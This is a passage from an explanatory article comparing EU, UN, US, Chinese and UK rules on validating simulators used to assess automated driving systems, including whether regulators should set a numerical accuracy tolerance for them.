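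After launch, manufacturers must report critical and significant occurrences. Connected Automated Driving's *UNECE GRVA adopts draft global regulation on automated driving systems* describes this reporting as a feedback loop for regulators.

Japan's representative told WP.29 in March that the rules depend more on safety management, the safety case and monitoring than on strict test methods and pass-or-fail criteria, according to GlobalAutoRegs' *Automated Driving Systems* (2026). This makes the rules flexible, but assessors have to work out many of the details themselves. The 2025 paper *Operationalization of Scenario-Based Safety Assessment of Automated Driving Systems* points out that the UN group developing the multi-pillar method supplied no tools for carrying it out. A guidance document is in preparation.

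### The United States, China and the United Kingdom

In the United States, manufacturers certify that their own vehicles meet federal safety standards. Those standards must be objective and measurable so that a company can determine for itself whether a vehicle complies. NHTSA generally acts afterwards, through investigations and recalls, so a company can rely heavily on simulation even if no federal official has assessed the simulator.

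The US vote for the global regulation does not change this by itself. According to NHTSA's *Notice and Request for Comment* (2026), each country is expected to start the process of adopting some or all of the text, but may decline if it gives its reasons in writing.

The Alliance for Automotive Innovation (2026), which represents most of the US car industry, supported the regulation but objected to its rules on simulation. It called them "extremely prescriptive" because they extend to the qualifications of individual employees, and complained that they set no clear benchmark for "sufficient" validation. Under such rules, a company could spend months documenting its staff and procedures and still not know how accurate its simulator has to be.

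China helped lead the work on the global regulation. Its representative told the UN working group in January that China's corresponding national rule is based on the UN draft, with additional and more detailed provisions. The meeting record doesn't show whether these include a numerical tolerance for simulators.

The UK's general type-approval law, which *The Road Vehicles and Non-Road Mobile Machinery (Type-Approval)* (2022) amended after Brexit, already sets conditions for virtual testing. The UK and the European Commission have also proposed letting simulation replace physical tests in other UN regulations, using No. 185 as the model. According to GlobalAutoRegs, a workshop on the proposal left several questions open, including how to define credibility levels, how to handle uncertainty and how large the safety margins should be.

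### Matching the simulator to the vehicle and the place

The rules differ in how closely a simulator has to match the vehicle and its ODD, and in what happens once there are real crashes to compare it with:

| Rules | ODD and vehicle | Numerical tolerance | Crashes after launch |
|---|---|---|---|
| EU Regulation 2022/1426 | Validation scenarios must cover as much of the ODD as possible; earlier results may carry over | None; the manufacturer justifies its own | Yearly report must show no inconsistency with the safety assessed before launch |
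| UN regulations | Manufacturer documents the simulator's scope and limits; all tests together must cover the ODD | No clear benchmark, according to the Alliance for Automotive Innovation | Manufacturer reports critical and significant occurrences |
| US federal rules | No review of the simulator before sale | None | Companies report crashes to NHTSA, with no link to a simulator |

Simulated tests can cover the ODD without matching the place where the shuttle will operate. Two cities can fit the description "urban streets, up to 50 km/h, in daylight" even though their drivers leave different gaps and crash at different rates. The EU's validation rules mention the behaviour of other road users only as an example of a component that the manufacturer may validate. A company could therefore check the shuttle's brakes and cameras thoroughly and never compare its simulated drivers with real drivers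 in the shuttle's city.

The EU also asks for validation scenarios sufficient to ensure that the simulator performs "in the same manner" outside them, which no finite set of tests can guarantee. The UN's earlier guidelines on the multi-pillar method are more realistic. As Lambertenghi and colleagues describe them, the guidelines recommend comparing virtual and physical tests and justifying any extrapolation beyond the validated scenarios.

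The manufacturer also has some say in how closely the vehicles match. An EU approval covers vehicles that don't differ in features that significantly affect the ADS. But the manufacturer may reuse validation results from an earlier assessment, and the credibility rules don't specify how similar the earlier vehicle must have been. If a new shuttle is two tonnes heavier than the earlier one, for example, the old braking tests may no longer apply.

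The EU's reporting rules come closest to requiring manufacturers to check simulated results against real-world driving. A manufacturer must report safety-critical occurrences without delay and send the authority a yearly summary, with events per hour or per kilometre. These rates account for the amount of driving, which is missing from NHTSA's crash reports, but the summaries go to authorities and not to the public. If the vehicles perform worse on the road than in the assessment before launch, the manufacturer has to address the problem. The reporting rules don't explicitly require it to recalibrate the simulator or repeat the validation, so it could change only the driving software.

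### Whether the rules should set a tolerance

The EU suggests a target for the safety of the ADS, but not for the accuracy of the simulator. Ciuffo, Dona and colleagues (2024) explain in *Interpretation of EU Regulation 2022/1426* that manufacturers could aim for no more than one death per 10 million hours of operation, or choose another measure that suits their service and ODD. To show this with 95% confidence from road driving alone, a fleet would have to operate for about 30 million hours without a death, or 750 million miles at an average of 25 mph. No company could do that before launch, so much of the evidence has to come from other sources, including simulators.

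The best argument for leaving the tolerance to the assessor is that the accuracy a test needs depends on how close the result is to a collision. Suppose a simulator's errors in the shuttle's stopping position are normally distributed, with a mean of zero and a standard deviation of 0.4 metres. If the simulated shuttle stops 1.5 metres short of the pedestrian, the simulator is accurate enough, because the chance that the real shuttle would reach the pedestrian is less than 1 in 10,000. If it stops 0.5 metres short, that chance is about 11%, and the test needs a more accurate simulator.

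A fixed number would also require an agreed measure, but Song and colleagues found no standard definition or metric for the realism of simulated scenarios. Real results also vary from run to run. In the GoMentum tests, the room left for the pedestrian differed by up to 11 metres between track runs of the same combination, so with a tolerance of one metre, some real runs would not have matched each other. A fixed number would also give companies an incentive to tune their simulators to it, or to fill the validation set with easy drives that bring down the average error.

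The argument against giving manufacturers discretion is that they choose the scenarios, measures and tolerance, then report whether they have met their own criteria. *Why Model Credibility Isn't Enough* calls the EU rules "general and qualitative" and recommends relying less on companies' declarations. The credibility rules don't require a company to give the authority its tolerance before the validation tests, so a company could find an error of 8% and then decide that 10% is acceptable.

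Assessors may not be able to catch this. The Alliance for Automotive Innovation doubts that any country has the technical capacity to review safety cases as deeply as the UN expects, and warns that authorities could judge the same simulation evidence differently. The concern is reasonable, although the industry has an interest in lighter review. Countries recognise one another's approvals under the agreement behind No. 185, so a weak assessment in one country could put vehicles on the roads in others.

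Song and colleagues describe one compromise, a method by Reisgys and colleagues that accepts a simulator if its error is within a tolerance derived from track tests. This avoids an arbitrary number, but badly controlled track tests, such as those at GoMentum with a dummy started by hand, could widen the tolerance and make a poor simulator easier to accept.

Regulators could instead prescribe how the tolerance is chosen, without setting its value. The company would give the authority its tolerance and simulated predictions before the track tests, and validate the simulation against data not used to calibrate it. A simulated pass would count only if its margin was comfortably larger than the measured error. For the shuttle, requiring a clearance of 1.2 metres, three times the standard deviation, would reduce the chance of wrongly passing a case exactly at the limit to about 1 in 740. The EU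 already requires safety margins but lets the manufacturer choose their size.

Such a rule would apply to individual situations, not to crash rates. The EU's yearly reports could provide the data to check a forecast crash rate, but neither the credibility rules nor the reporting rules require the manufacturer to supply one before launch.
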